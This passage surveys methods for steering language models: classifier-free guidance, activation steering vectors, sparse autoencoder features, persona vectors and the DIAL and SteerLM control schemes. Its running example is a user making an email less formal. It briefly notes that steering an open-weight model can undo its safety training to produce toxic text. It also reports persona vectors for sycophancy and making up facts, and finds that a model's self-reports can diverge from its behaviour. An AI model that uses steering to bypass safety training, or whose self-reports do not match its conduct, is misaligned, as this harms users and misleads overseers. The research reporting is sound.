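The last factor is the classifier's estimate of how well the text fits the instruction. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to *p*(text | instruction) / *p*(text), and a language model can compute both probabilities. Substituting them gives the formula above, which needs no classifier. Image models need special training to work without a description, but for a language model, leaving the instruction out of the prompt is enough.

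The derivation also connects guidance to the idea of a prompt as evidence, because guidance counts the instruction *a* times. If "less formal" triples the odds that the coming text is informal, then at *a* = 2 it multiplies them by roughly nine. The figure is approximate because the program rescales the probabilities at each token, before the rest of the sentence has been generated.

Guidance amplifies side effects along with the intended change. Suppose the email has a 5 per cent chance of stopping after its first sentence, and the instruction raises that to 15 per cent because informal emails are often short. Guidance at *a* = 2 raises it to 37 per cent.

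### From extra models to a second prompt

Researchers were changing token probabilities in this way before chatbots became popular, but the early methods needed extra models. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models; Dathathri et al., 2019) uses a small classifier to rate the text for some property and adjusts the main model's activations at each token to raise the rating. DExperts (2021) uses two smaller models, one trained on text with the wanted property and the other on text with the opposite property, and adds the difference between their scores to the main model's scores.

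Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) point out in *PreAdD* that PPLM needs gradients, the calculations normally used to train a model, while methods like DExperts need only the scores for the next token. Both approaches usually require training data for each new property. *PreAdD* replaces the extra models with an extra prompt, using the same formula as classifier-free guidance.

Pei and colleagues' main test used negative strengths. They gave OPT-6.7B, a model not trained to follow instructions, the beginnings of 1,000 highly toxic texts to continue. Its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.375 on an automatic scale. Adding a prompt that asked for non-toxic text raised this to 0.441, an example of how unreliably bans work in prompts. When they instead used a prompt that described the text as toxic and applied it at *a* = −1, toxicity fell to 0.299. Human raters judged 44 per cent of those continuations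 toxic, compared with 56 per cent of the model's ordinary ones. Pike could similarly write "make this email as stiff as possible" and set a negative strength, so that guidance pushes the model away from stiff text.

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on a chatbot, GPT4All, with standing instructions such as "write a sad response", using the chatbot's default instruction as the comparison prompt. At *a* = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the standing instruction better in 75 per cent of comparisons, and the answers remained just as relevant to the user's question. The 611 votes covered six strengths, so each figure rests on only about 100 votes. In one example, the chatbot was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. It did not do so under ordinary prompting, but at *a* = 5 its answer began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

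Companies have since trained their models to follow instructions much more closely, but that training also gives a model a default manner that prompts have to overcome. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, used guidance to weaken that default manner. They compare a custom system message with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and call the guidance setting "system prompt strength". Their values are 1 lower than the usual *a*, so a strength of 1 corresponds to *a* = 2.

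In one test, similar to Pike's problem, they asked five open-weight models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and measured how far the text missed the target reading level on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. Guidance reduced the average miss from 2.7 school grades under ordinary prompting to 2.2 at *a* = 2 and 2.1 at *a* = 3, so most of the error remained.

Guidance also made the wording of instructions matter less. Dong and colleagues gave one model five versions of the same instructions. Under ordinary prompting, it followed 57 to 64 per cent of the instructions, depending on the version. At *a* = 2 the range was 65 to 69 per cent, and the version that had scored lowest under ordinary prompting scored highest.

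Side effects appeared when the models had to stay in a role. In one test, a model given a role, such as medical assistant, had to answer questions within that role and refuse all others. Under ordinary prompting, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights answered 99 per cent of the legitimate questions and refused 18 per cent of the others. At *a* = 3 it refused 81 per cent of the others but answered 44 per cent of the legitimate ones. Dong and colleagues write at one point that answers to legitimate questions held steady, but in their results the share answered fell in all five models.

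This problem depended heavily on the comparison prompt. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default message with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, Llama still answered 97 per cent of the legitimate questions at *a* = 3, and refused 55 per cent of the off-topic ones. The new comparison isolated the behaviour they wanted to suppress. However, it made the smallest Qwen model refuse fewer off-topic questions than before. Pike's two prompts should likewise differ only in formality, because guidance will exaggerate any other difference between them.

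Some newer work brings back a trained component. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) trains a small add-on that rewards following the system message during decoding, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

### Accuracy and cost

The tests reported in *DIAL* include a direct comparison between guidance and ordinary prompting on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or word. A response passes only if it follows every instruction in its prompt. The table shows the percentage that passed:

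| Model | Ordinary prompting | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 21.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 30.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 21.3 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 19.0 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 50.1 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 14.0 | 64.7 | 67.1 |

Guidance at *a* = 1 should match ordinary prompting exactly, but the measured results differed by up to 2.4 points, so gaps of that size mean little. Gemma, Llama, Phi and Ministral gained more than that, Qwen gained nothing, and LFM2.5 may have lost a little. The two models that were worst at following prompts gained most and the best one gained nothing, which suggests that guidance would not improve the accuracy of the strongest current models much. The main attraction of guidance for Pike is its adjustable strength.

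Half strength produced much less than half the effect. Gemma passed 9.6 per cent of the time with no instruction, and at *a* = 0.5 its pass rate had risen only about a fifth of the way to the rate with ordinary prompting. IFEval marks each response pass or fail, so it can't show whether a response came halfway to what the prompt asked for. *DIAL* tested personas, such as being humorous, on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more relevant to tone. There too, expression rose less evenly with guidance than with the trained adapter that *DIAL* proposes as a substitute that needs less compute. Equal steps in *a* therefore don't guarantee equal changes in the finished text, since each token changes the context for the next.

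Guidance takes more computation because the model has to process two prompts for every token it writes. On Gemma-2-9B, running in the widely used serving program vLLM, throughput fell to 86 per cent of normal with one request at a time, and to 41 per cent with 256 at once. A single request leaves much of the chip idle, so the second calculation adds fairly little time, but a busy server has no such spare capacity. Pike would hardly notice the delay on one email, while a company serving thousands of people would need about twice the hardware.

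The computing power used for guidance could instead run a larger model with ordinary prompting. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice their size on nine benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five. The guided models did better on two of the others, and the larger models did better on the remaining two.

### Where guidance breaks down

At high strengths the text stops making sense. In *DIAL*'s tests, coherence declined above *a* = 2, and Pei and colleagues found that text tended to degenerate beyond about 2.5 in either direction. The GPT4All answers stayed relevant up to *a* = 3, so the limit varies with the model and the pair of prompts. Dong and colleagues recommend staying between 1.5 and 2 on this scale unless the model still fails to follow the instruction.

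Part of the failure comes from the formula, which boosts tokens according to how much likelier the instruction makes them, even if they remain very unlikely. Suppose "Yo" has a probability of 0.00001 as the first word without the instruction and 0.001 with it. Ordinary prompting would almost never produce it. At *a* = 2 its probability is 4 per cent, and at *a* = 3 it is 58 per cent, well ahead of "Hey". The next token might be just as strange, and each strange token makes the context odder. Applying top-p to *p*<sub>with</sub> before combining the distributions would remove "Yo", although it wouldn't stop the model from overdoing the words that remain.

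Strong guidance can also damage reasoning. When Sanchez and colleagues applied it to models working through arithmetic problems, a low strength produced more answers in the required form and more correct ones. At high strengths, the answers were still in the required form but were more often wrong. If a model reasons before it writes, guiding only the email itself would probably be safer.

A more basic obstacle is that a hosted model may not allow guidance at all. For each token, a developer using a company's service would have to see the probabilities of all the plausible next tokens under both prompts, choose a token, and send the text so far back as the start of the reply. Pei and colleagues thought this was possible with GPT-3, though inefficient. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return probabilities, and Fable 5.2 doesn't let the developer start the reply, so only the companies that run these models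 could add guidance to them. Pike would have to use an open-weight model, which might well write a worse email than the hosted model she can steer only by prompting.

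## Adding directions to the model's activations

Classifier-free guidance runs the model on two prompts for every token and compares the results. A steering vector needs only one comparison of the model's activations, made in advance. A program then adds the vector to the activations while the model writes, which takes almost no computing time. But this requires access to the model's weights, so Pike would again need an open-weight model.

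### Building a vector for informality

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that say the same thing formally and informally.
2. Run the model on every text and record its activations at one chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the informal texts, average those for the formal texts, and subtract the formal average from the informal one. The difference is the steering vector.
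4. Give the model an ordinary prompt. While it writes, multiply the vector by the steering strength and add the result to the activations at the same layer.
5. Let the remaining layers carry on as usual, and repeat the addition for the next token.

If *h* stands for the activations at one token, *m* for the two averages and *λ* for the steering strength, the new activations are

*h′* = *h* + *λ*(*m*<sub>informal</sub> − *m*<sub>formal</sub>)

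Real activations are long lists. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers for each token. The arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the formal emails average (1, 3) and the informal ones average (3, 2). The vector is then (2, −1), and a model whose activations start at (1, 3) moves as follows:

| Strength | New activations | Where that is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | The formal average |
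| 0.5 | (2, 2.5) | Halfway between the averages |
| 1 | (3, 2) | The informal average |
| 4 | (9, −1) | Far outside normal values |

Nothing in training taught the later layers what to do with activations like (9, −1), and in practice the text breaks down.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of emails have in common, such as greetings and mentions of deliveries, but keeps every difference between them. If Pike's informal examples were also shorter, the vector would push the model towards shorter emails too, so the emails in each pair should match in length and facts.

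The vector moves every text by the same amount, wherever it starts. This suits requests like "slightly less formal than this draft", which prompts handle badly, but it works less well for the four hundred emails. At strength 0.5, an already fairly informal email at (2.5, 2.25) would move to (3.5, 1.75), past the informal average.

### From word arithmetic to activation addition

By 2013, researchers could solve some analogies by adding and subtracting the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represented single words. By 2016, they could add a smile to a face by shifting an image model's activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a language model reproduce a chosen sentence almost exactly, but they had to run a separate search for each sentence.

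Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector by subtraction instead of searching for one. Their method, Activation Addition, is described in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and can use a single pair of prompts. For example, it can subtract the model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When this vector was added, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another vector made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90 per cent of its texts, compared with about 2 per cent normally.

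Turner and colleagues also hoped that vectors would bring out abilities that prompts can't. Their example is a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the means to write eloquent mathematics, but perhaps no prompt would make it do so, because its training data never combined the two. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering leads to internal states that no prompt produces, which fits this idea but doesn't show that the new states are useful.

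In a test on toxic language, Activation Addition lowered the average toxicity of one older model's text from 0.134 to 0.112. The guidance method of Pei and colleagues lowered it to 0.122 but produced much less fluent text. A prompt raised it to 0.200. On the newer LLaMA-3, Activation Addition lowered toxicity only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108.

### Choosing the layer, the strength and the examples

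Researchers usually steer at the middle layers, but these are only a starting point because another layer may work better. Turner and colleagues also recommend starting in the middle, yet their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 and became less effective at later layers.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered seven models from one language to another and found no single best layer for doing so. In a small Qwen model with 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best from layer 17 onwards, while steering from Chinese to English worked across a much wider range of layers. If formality is similar, a layer that works well for making emails less formal may work poorly for making them more formal.

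Srivastav also checked that the vector's direction mattered, since any large change to the activations might disrupt a model enough to change its language. At layer 18, adding the language vector made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random vector of the same size.

Steering strength has no common unit. Srivastav defined a strength of 1 as the average gap between the two languages along the chosen direction, and used a strength of 5 in that comparison. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15, and other methods use values in the hundreds. A strength of 4 was far too much in the two-number example, but a higher strength may work in a real model if the gap between the averages is small compared with the activations as a whole. Pike would have to find the usable range by trying several strengths on her emails.

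Researchers have used anything from one pair of examples to 20,000, and the content of the pairs may matter more than their number. A blog post that became popular in November 2026 showed that GPT-6 Astra could improve a small Qwen model's mathematics by editing its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit amounted to activation steering. Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote short artificial texts with and without repetition and used the difference between them as a direction. These texts worked substantially better than Qwen's own outputs, perhaps because artificial pairs are easier to keep alike in every respect except repetition.

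The pairs can also be the same request with and without an instruction. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues used such pairs to make vectors for output format, length and the inclusion of particular words. Pike could in principle add a length vector to keep her email from getting shorter, provided the two vectors didn't interfere.

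### Ready-made directions: features and neurons

With a sparse autoencoder, the user doesn't have to collect examples. It is a separate network that learns to reproduce a model's activations through a much wider middle layer, while keeping most of the numbers in that layer at zero. Each of these numbers is a feature with its own direction in the activations. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which might all be about baseball.

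To steer with a feature, a program fixes it at a chosen value and converts the features back into activations. This conversion never reproduces the original activations perfectly, so the program also adds back whatever was missed. Unlike adding a vector, this method sets the feature to the same level whatever its starting value. If an informality feature stood at 20 in one email and 90 in another, the program could set both to 100. That could help make four hundred emails sound alike, but making each draft slightly less formal would need a different value for each one.

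A steering vector for a concept doesn't always match the feature labelled with that concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features of a small Gemma model. The feature labelled with the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. The vector may contain little of that feature even though it steers towards the concept, or the label may be wrong.

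The model's own neurons may provide enough directions for steering. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that, when it switches on, adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activations, so it already works like a small steering vector whose strength depends on the text. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting single neurons, because many switch on for unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add as well as what switches them on. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about a Gospel, and adds "John" both times. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

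In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons in open-weight models and used each neuron's fixed list of numbers as a steering vector. These vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, but needed no labelled examples or separately trained network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, likewise found that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap were interested in safety, so somebody would still have to look for a neuron that controls formality.

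### AxBench: prompts against vectors and features

Most papers on steering compare one vector with another, but AxBench, published in 2025, compares steering with prompting, which is the comparison that matters to Pike. It gives a model an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and steers it to include a concept, such as baseball. For the prompting method, a second language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept. A language model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept.

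The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. A fluent answer that fully follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept is rated 2, 2 and 1, and scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. An answer rated 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, whether it is a good poem that never mentions baseball or gibberish about baseball.

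With Gemma-2-9B, the average scores out of 2 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| Difference of means (the recipe above) | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.191 |

Prompting scored more than three times as high as the steering vectors and more than five times as high as the features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders, mainly because the features had poor labels, which came from language models. To relabel the features, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They matched each tag to the feature that switched on for most posts with that tag and few without it. They dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas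 AxBench had used the same strength for all.

With these changes, features did nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still not as well as prompting. This shows that some features steer well, although keeping only the best matches leaves some concepts a user might want without a feature. The tags were also mostly topics, so Pike can't tell from this test how well features control tone.

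Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that companies train models to follow written instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. This advantage matters for judging how well researchers understand activations, but it matters less to Pike, who can use whichever method works. For her, the greater weakness of AxBench is that it rewards including a concept fully, when she wants only a small change.

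### Vectors, prompts and both together

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested several steering strengths in longer text. They had 13 open-weight models summarise chats, news stories and scientific papers, and steered the summaries' topic, sentiment, reading difficulty and toxicity. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the property being steered. The table shows average scores for the smallest Llama model on news stories. A higher topic score means a stronger focus on the chosen topic, and a lower difficulty score means simpler text.

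| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, strength −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| Vector, strength −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| Neutral prompt, no vector | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 |
| Prompt asking for more of the property | 0.16 | 0.27 | 5.00 |

For this model, a vector at strength 1 had about the same effect as a prompt, and at strength 2 it changed topic and sentiment far more than the prompt did. In larger models, prompts and vectors were equally effective because prompting improved more with size. Strong vectors damaged the quality of the summaries, while prompts had almost no effect on it.

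Combining a prompt with a vector gave the best results. In a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, a vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by roughly 0.5, but with a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. This suggests that Pike could write "less formal" in the prompt and use a weak vector to adjust how informal the text is.

Side effects were smaller than the results for prompting would suggest. Steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, but otherwise the vectors mostly did not change the other measured properties. Braun and colleagues did not measure length, and each prompt fixed the number of sentences, so their result doesn't show whether an informality vector would shorten Pike's email.

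Toxicity was also the one property that a vector alone could hardly produce at moderate strengths, presumably because of the models' safety training. Combining the vector with a prompt that asked for toxic text produced it without ruining the writing. Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can therefore undo some of its safety training, as well as make its writing less stiff.

### How over-steering shows

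An over-steered text can look normal. When Braun and colleagues raised the strength above 2, the first problem to appear was invented facts that suited the property. For example, steering towards positive sentiment could make a model add good news that wasn't in the article. Sentiment vectors did this much more than reading-difficulty vectors, which is mildly encouraging for Pike because formality, like reading difficulty, is a matter of style. But a warm email to Mr Barnes might still offer him a discount that nobody had agreed to.

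At higher strengths, the models repeated words connected with the property, over and over. Larger models held out longer before their text fell apart.

Srivastav found that adding a direction too strongly, or at the wrong layer, could also change the meaning of an answer or break its format. Strong additions in the late layers were especially likely to cause repetition. To separate changes in meaning from broken formatting, Srivastav gave models 200 school science questions and calculated accuracy twice, once for all answers and once for only those in a valid format. If a model gives the right answer in an invalid format, that lowers only the first score.

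Steering failures are hardest to catch when the replies still pass the test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's standing instructions and a user's request, such as whether a reply should open with "Hello" or "Greetings". The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 usually sided with the user, and the researchers steered it towards the developer. With one vector, a short checking program counted 27.6 per cent of replies as obeying the developer, about twice the normal rate, but 98.3 per cent of all the replies were repetition loops.

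Pike's script could make the same mistake. If it checked only for "forty chairs" and the two dates, it would pass an email that repeated them for a page. To avoid this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues labelled the quality of every reply and counted only the genuine ones. On that stricter measure, their best vector raised obedience from 13.2 per cent to 53.0 per cent.

The direction that most clearly separated the two kinds of reply in the activations was different from that best vector, and it raised obedience to only 15.6 per cent. A direction can be good for detecting a property but bad for producing it, so Pike couldn't choose a vector by checking how well it sorts formal emails from informal ones.

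### Is a steering vector a slider?

A slider for formality should make the text steadily more formal as its setting increases, even when the user also moves a slider for length. Many researchers expect vectors to behave this way because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. In 2024 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described two parts of this idea. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of a concept, and "composition as addition" means that adding two directions combines their concepts.

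Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to the assumptions that scaling a vector only changes the strength of its effect and that adding two vectors combines their effects. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a common language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. Moving a slider based on this vector would switch the model from one task to another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

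These vectors came from a search designed to find such behaviour, so they don't show that an average of ordinary emails would ever behave this way. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector, and that trained vectors steer better than averages anyway. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors often works and that some directions may be linear. But the experiments show that Pike can't assume a direction is linear, so if strengths of 0.5 and 1 give her good emails, she still has to test 1.5.

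The other evidence suggests that ordinary vectors are roughly linear over a limited range. In the summaries, each step in strength from −2 to 1 raised sentiment by 0.22 to 0.28, which is even enough for a slider, but the step from 1 to 2 raised it by 0.59. Topic moved in the right direction at every step, but by amounts that ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. Reading difficulty, which is probably the closest measure to formality, fell by about 1 between strengths 0 and 1 and then rose again, although the scores at strength 2 were so scattered that the rise may be chance. Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which a vector adds evenly to the log odds of a character, is also consistent with an effect that looks even at small settings.

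Directions can sometimes be usefully combined too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' best vector was the average of four, each trained on a different conflict, such as past against present tense. At a strength of 5, the average raised obedience to 39.5 per cent, compared with 11 to 26 per cent for the four separate vectors. But those four had the same purpose, while Pike would be combining formality with length. Even the best vector worked unevenly. The researchers tested two versions of each conflict with the instructions swapped, so the developer asked for the past tense in one version and the present in the other. The vector worked very well on one version of the tense conflict but had almost no effect on the other, and the same happened with a conflict between JSON and plain text.

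A vector can also work on one text and fail on the next. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, attributes this problem to the assumption that one direction fits every input. Averages hide the problem, so a slider that is even on average over 250 news stories could still do nothing to the email about the chairs.

One way to fix this is to vary the strength with the text. In ZhiW's analysis, GPT-6 Astra's edit to the Qwen model always pushes in the same direction, but the size of the push depends on the current activations. ZhiW's group then trained a second vector to determine how strong the push should be, which improved the results further. A formality control like this could push hard when the model is about to write "We regret to inform you" and not push when it is about to write a date.

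Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, instead penalise a push according to how much it changes the next-token distribution. They add their vectors just before the model turns its activations into token scores. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects there, so limiting the length is a poor safeguard. For small pushes, the change in the distribution (measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence) is approximately

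½ × the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores

with each token weighted by its original probability.

In the earlier example, the email can open with "Dear", "Hello" or "Hey", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Raising all three scores by 1 carries no penalty, because the probabilities stay the same. Raising only "Hey" by 1 carries a penalty of ½ × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.045, and raising only "Dear" by 1 carries a penalty of ½ × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12. The method searches for vectors that produce a high reward with a low penalty of this kind.

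It reached the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, and its text was about as coherent and varied as text from best-of-*N* sampling. However, it fits new vectors for every prompt by generating many answers and scoring each one. Pike would need the numerical score she still lacks, and she would get a single improved email instead of a control she could adjust.

### Persona vectors

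Companies have a use for steering vectors that doesn't depend on fine control. Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors applies the recipe to a model's character. Given a trait and a short description of it, a language model writes questions and pairs of standing instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model being studied answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two sets of answers. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

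A persona vector can measure a trait as well as change it. In the two-number example, multiplying each activation by the matching number in the vector (2, −1) and adding the results gives −1 for the formal average and 4 for the informal one. An email with activations (2, 2.5) gives 1.5, halfway between them. Anthropic's researchers used such measurements to detect shifts in a model's character and flag training data likely to cause them.

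When training had already given a model a bad trait, subtracting the trait's vector while the model wrote reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. The vector already supplied the trait, so training built less of it into the weights. The model also kept more of its general ability than it did with subtraction.

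Steering how a model describes itself may not change how it behaves. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same vectors to four open-weight models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. Largely separate directions controlled the answers and the choices, so a vector that makes a model call itself cautious could leave it taking as many risks as before.

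## Training a model to take a control signal apart from the prompt

A model isn't trained to respond to a steering vector, which is probably one reason strong steering degrades the text. Developers can instead train a model, or a small addition to one, to respond to a control signal such as a label or a number. Pike would then write her prompt as usual and set the formality separately.

### Labels and levels

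Before ChatGPT, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on text that always began with a control code, a label for where the text came from. The codes included Wikipedia, Reviews (for Amazon reviews), and Horror and Legal (for Reddit forums). From this training, the model learned to write differently after each code. Given the opening "A knife", it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well" after the Reviews code, and wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider after the Horror code.

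Some codes were more specific. A star rating after the Reviews code set how favourable the review was. A web address could set the topic and the date, even if the page didn't exist. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the address contained 2007, and about Trump and May if it contained 2018.

With a code, users don't have to work out what wording makes a text sound like a review, but they can choose only from the codes on the list. CTRL had about 50. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) tested CTRL on seven topics, and it had no matching code for two of them, the military and space. A code also brings everything else typical of its source. Pike could pick the code for a forum where people write casually, but the model might then write about what people discuss there instead of about moving her delivery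 of chairs.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the labels with numbers. Their team at Nvidia chose seven attributes, including humour, creativity and toxicity, and gave each a level from 0 to 9. The training had four steps:

1. Train one model to rate answers on all seven attributes, using conversations that people have already rated.
2. Have that model rate the answers in a larger collection.
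3. Train a second model to write each answer when given the request and the answer's ratings. Poor answers are useful here too, because the model learns what a low rating looks like.
4. Have the second model write new answers with quality set to 9, rate them with the first model, and train the second model again on those answers and the ratings they actually received.

The levels worked, but their effects were not evenly spaced. On requests chosen to provoke offensive answers, average toxicity (scored automatically from 0 to 1) was 0.063 at level 0, 0.086 at level 3, 0.096 at level 6 and 0.104 at level 9, so more than half of the rise came in the first third of the scale. Humour sometimes changed abruptly between levels. Asked for a joke, the model replied "I don't know any jokes" at level 6 and below, and told one at level 9. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list at low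 levels and added a reminder to brush your teeth at level 6.

According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the original SteerLM training did nothing explicit to make answers match the requested levels. SteerLM 2.0 has the model write several answers to each request and trains it towards the ones whose ratings match those levels. Formality isn't one of the seven attributes, and adding an attribute takes new ratings and more training. *HelpSteer* (2023) had to combine two collections of rated answers to get nine attributes.

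Both systems put the signal in the same text as the prompt. Two systems from late 2026 instead receive it through a control channel, an input separate from the text the model reads.

### DIAL: an instruction with a number attached

DIAL, released in October 2026, trains a small adapter to edit a language model's activations without changing the model's weights. For Gemma-2-9B, which has 9 billion weights, the adapter has 20.6 million. The user gives the model a request, and gives the adapter an instruction in ordinary words and a number for how strongly to follow it. For example, Pike could ask the model to rewrite her email and keep the facts, and give the adapter the instruction "make it less formal" with a strength of 0.7.

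Nobody has a collection of emails that follow "make it less formal" at a strength of 0.7, so the training needs another source of examples. DIAL uses classifier-free guidance, which can produce a next-token distribution for any instruction at any strength by running the model twice. The adapter learns to imitate those distributions in a single run:

1. The program picks a request and an instruction, and draws a level between 0.5 and 2.
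2. The model writes an answer with the adapter set to that level. Only the adapter receives the instruction.
3. For every token of that answer, the program uses the unedited model to compute the guided distribution at the chosen level. This serves as the teacher.
4. The program adjusts the adapter's weights to bring the edited model's predictions closer to the teacher's.

In the earlier example of an email that opens with "Dear", "Hello" or "Hey", the adapter would learn to give "Hey" a probability of 0.22 at level 0.5 and 0.73 at level 2. It is trained on answers written with its own edits, so it also learns to continue from them. The training needs only requests and instructions, not sample answers or ratings. The general-use version learned from 98,625 instructions.

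The adapter works at one layer, about halfway through the model. For each token, it looks at the instruction, the current activations and those of the last 16 tokens. From these it predicts a direction *u* and a threshold *τ*, which depends on the level. It then measures how far the activations *h* already point in that direction, and moves them only if they fall short of the threshold:

*h′* = *h* + max(0, *τ* − *u* · *h*) × *u*

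The two-number example shows how this differs from adding a fixed vector. Suppose *u* is (0.8, −0.6) and *τ* is 1:

| Activations before | *u* · *h* | Activations after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), the formal average | −1 | (2.6, 1.8) |
| (2.5, 2.25), already fairly informal | 0.65 | (2.78, 2.04) |
| (3, 2), the informal average | 1.2 | (3, 2), unchanged |

At half strength, a fixed vector pushed the second, fairly informal email past the informal average. Here that email hardly moves, while the stiff one moves a long way. In the real adapter, the direction and threshold also change from token to token, so it could in principle leave a date unsteered. The adapter then partly restores the original size of the activations, by an amount it also learns, to help keep the text coherent.

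### How well the level works

*DIAL* reports tests on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, using 100 concepts that the adapter had not met in training. The table shows average scores on Gemma-2-9B, with guidance for comparison:

| Level | Concept, DIAL | Fluency, DIAL | Concept, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.46 |
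| 2 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.58 |

An ordinary prompt scored 1.29 for the concept, the same as DIAL at level 1.5, so the adapter can express it less strongly than prompting does or slightly more strongly. Most of the change in the score occurs below level 1, and fluency falls as the level rises.

Changing the wording of the prompt works much less well. The researchers added "Follow this instruction very slightly" to the prompt, then tried stronger wordings up to "extremely". Across this range, the concept score rose by only about 0.2, while DIAL's rose by 1.18 or 1.40, depending on which model judged the answers. Even "very slightly" scored at least 1.15 out of 2. Writing the level into the prompt as a number worked no better. This is the best evidence so far that Pike's adverb is a poor control.

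However, the averages don't show how much any single email would change. Each answer was scored 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, so an average of 0.93 could mean that most answers contained a little of it, or that about half contained a lot. Pike would be happy with an adapter that made every email slightly less formal, but not with one that left half of them stiff and made the other half breezy. The persona test's scores for Gemma are also averages, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they rose from 12 without the instruction to 76 at level 1 and 91 at level 2.

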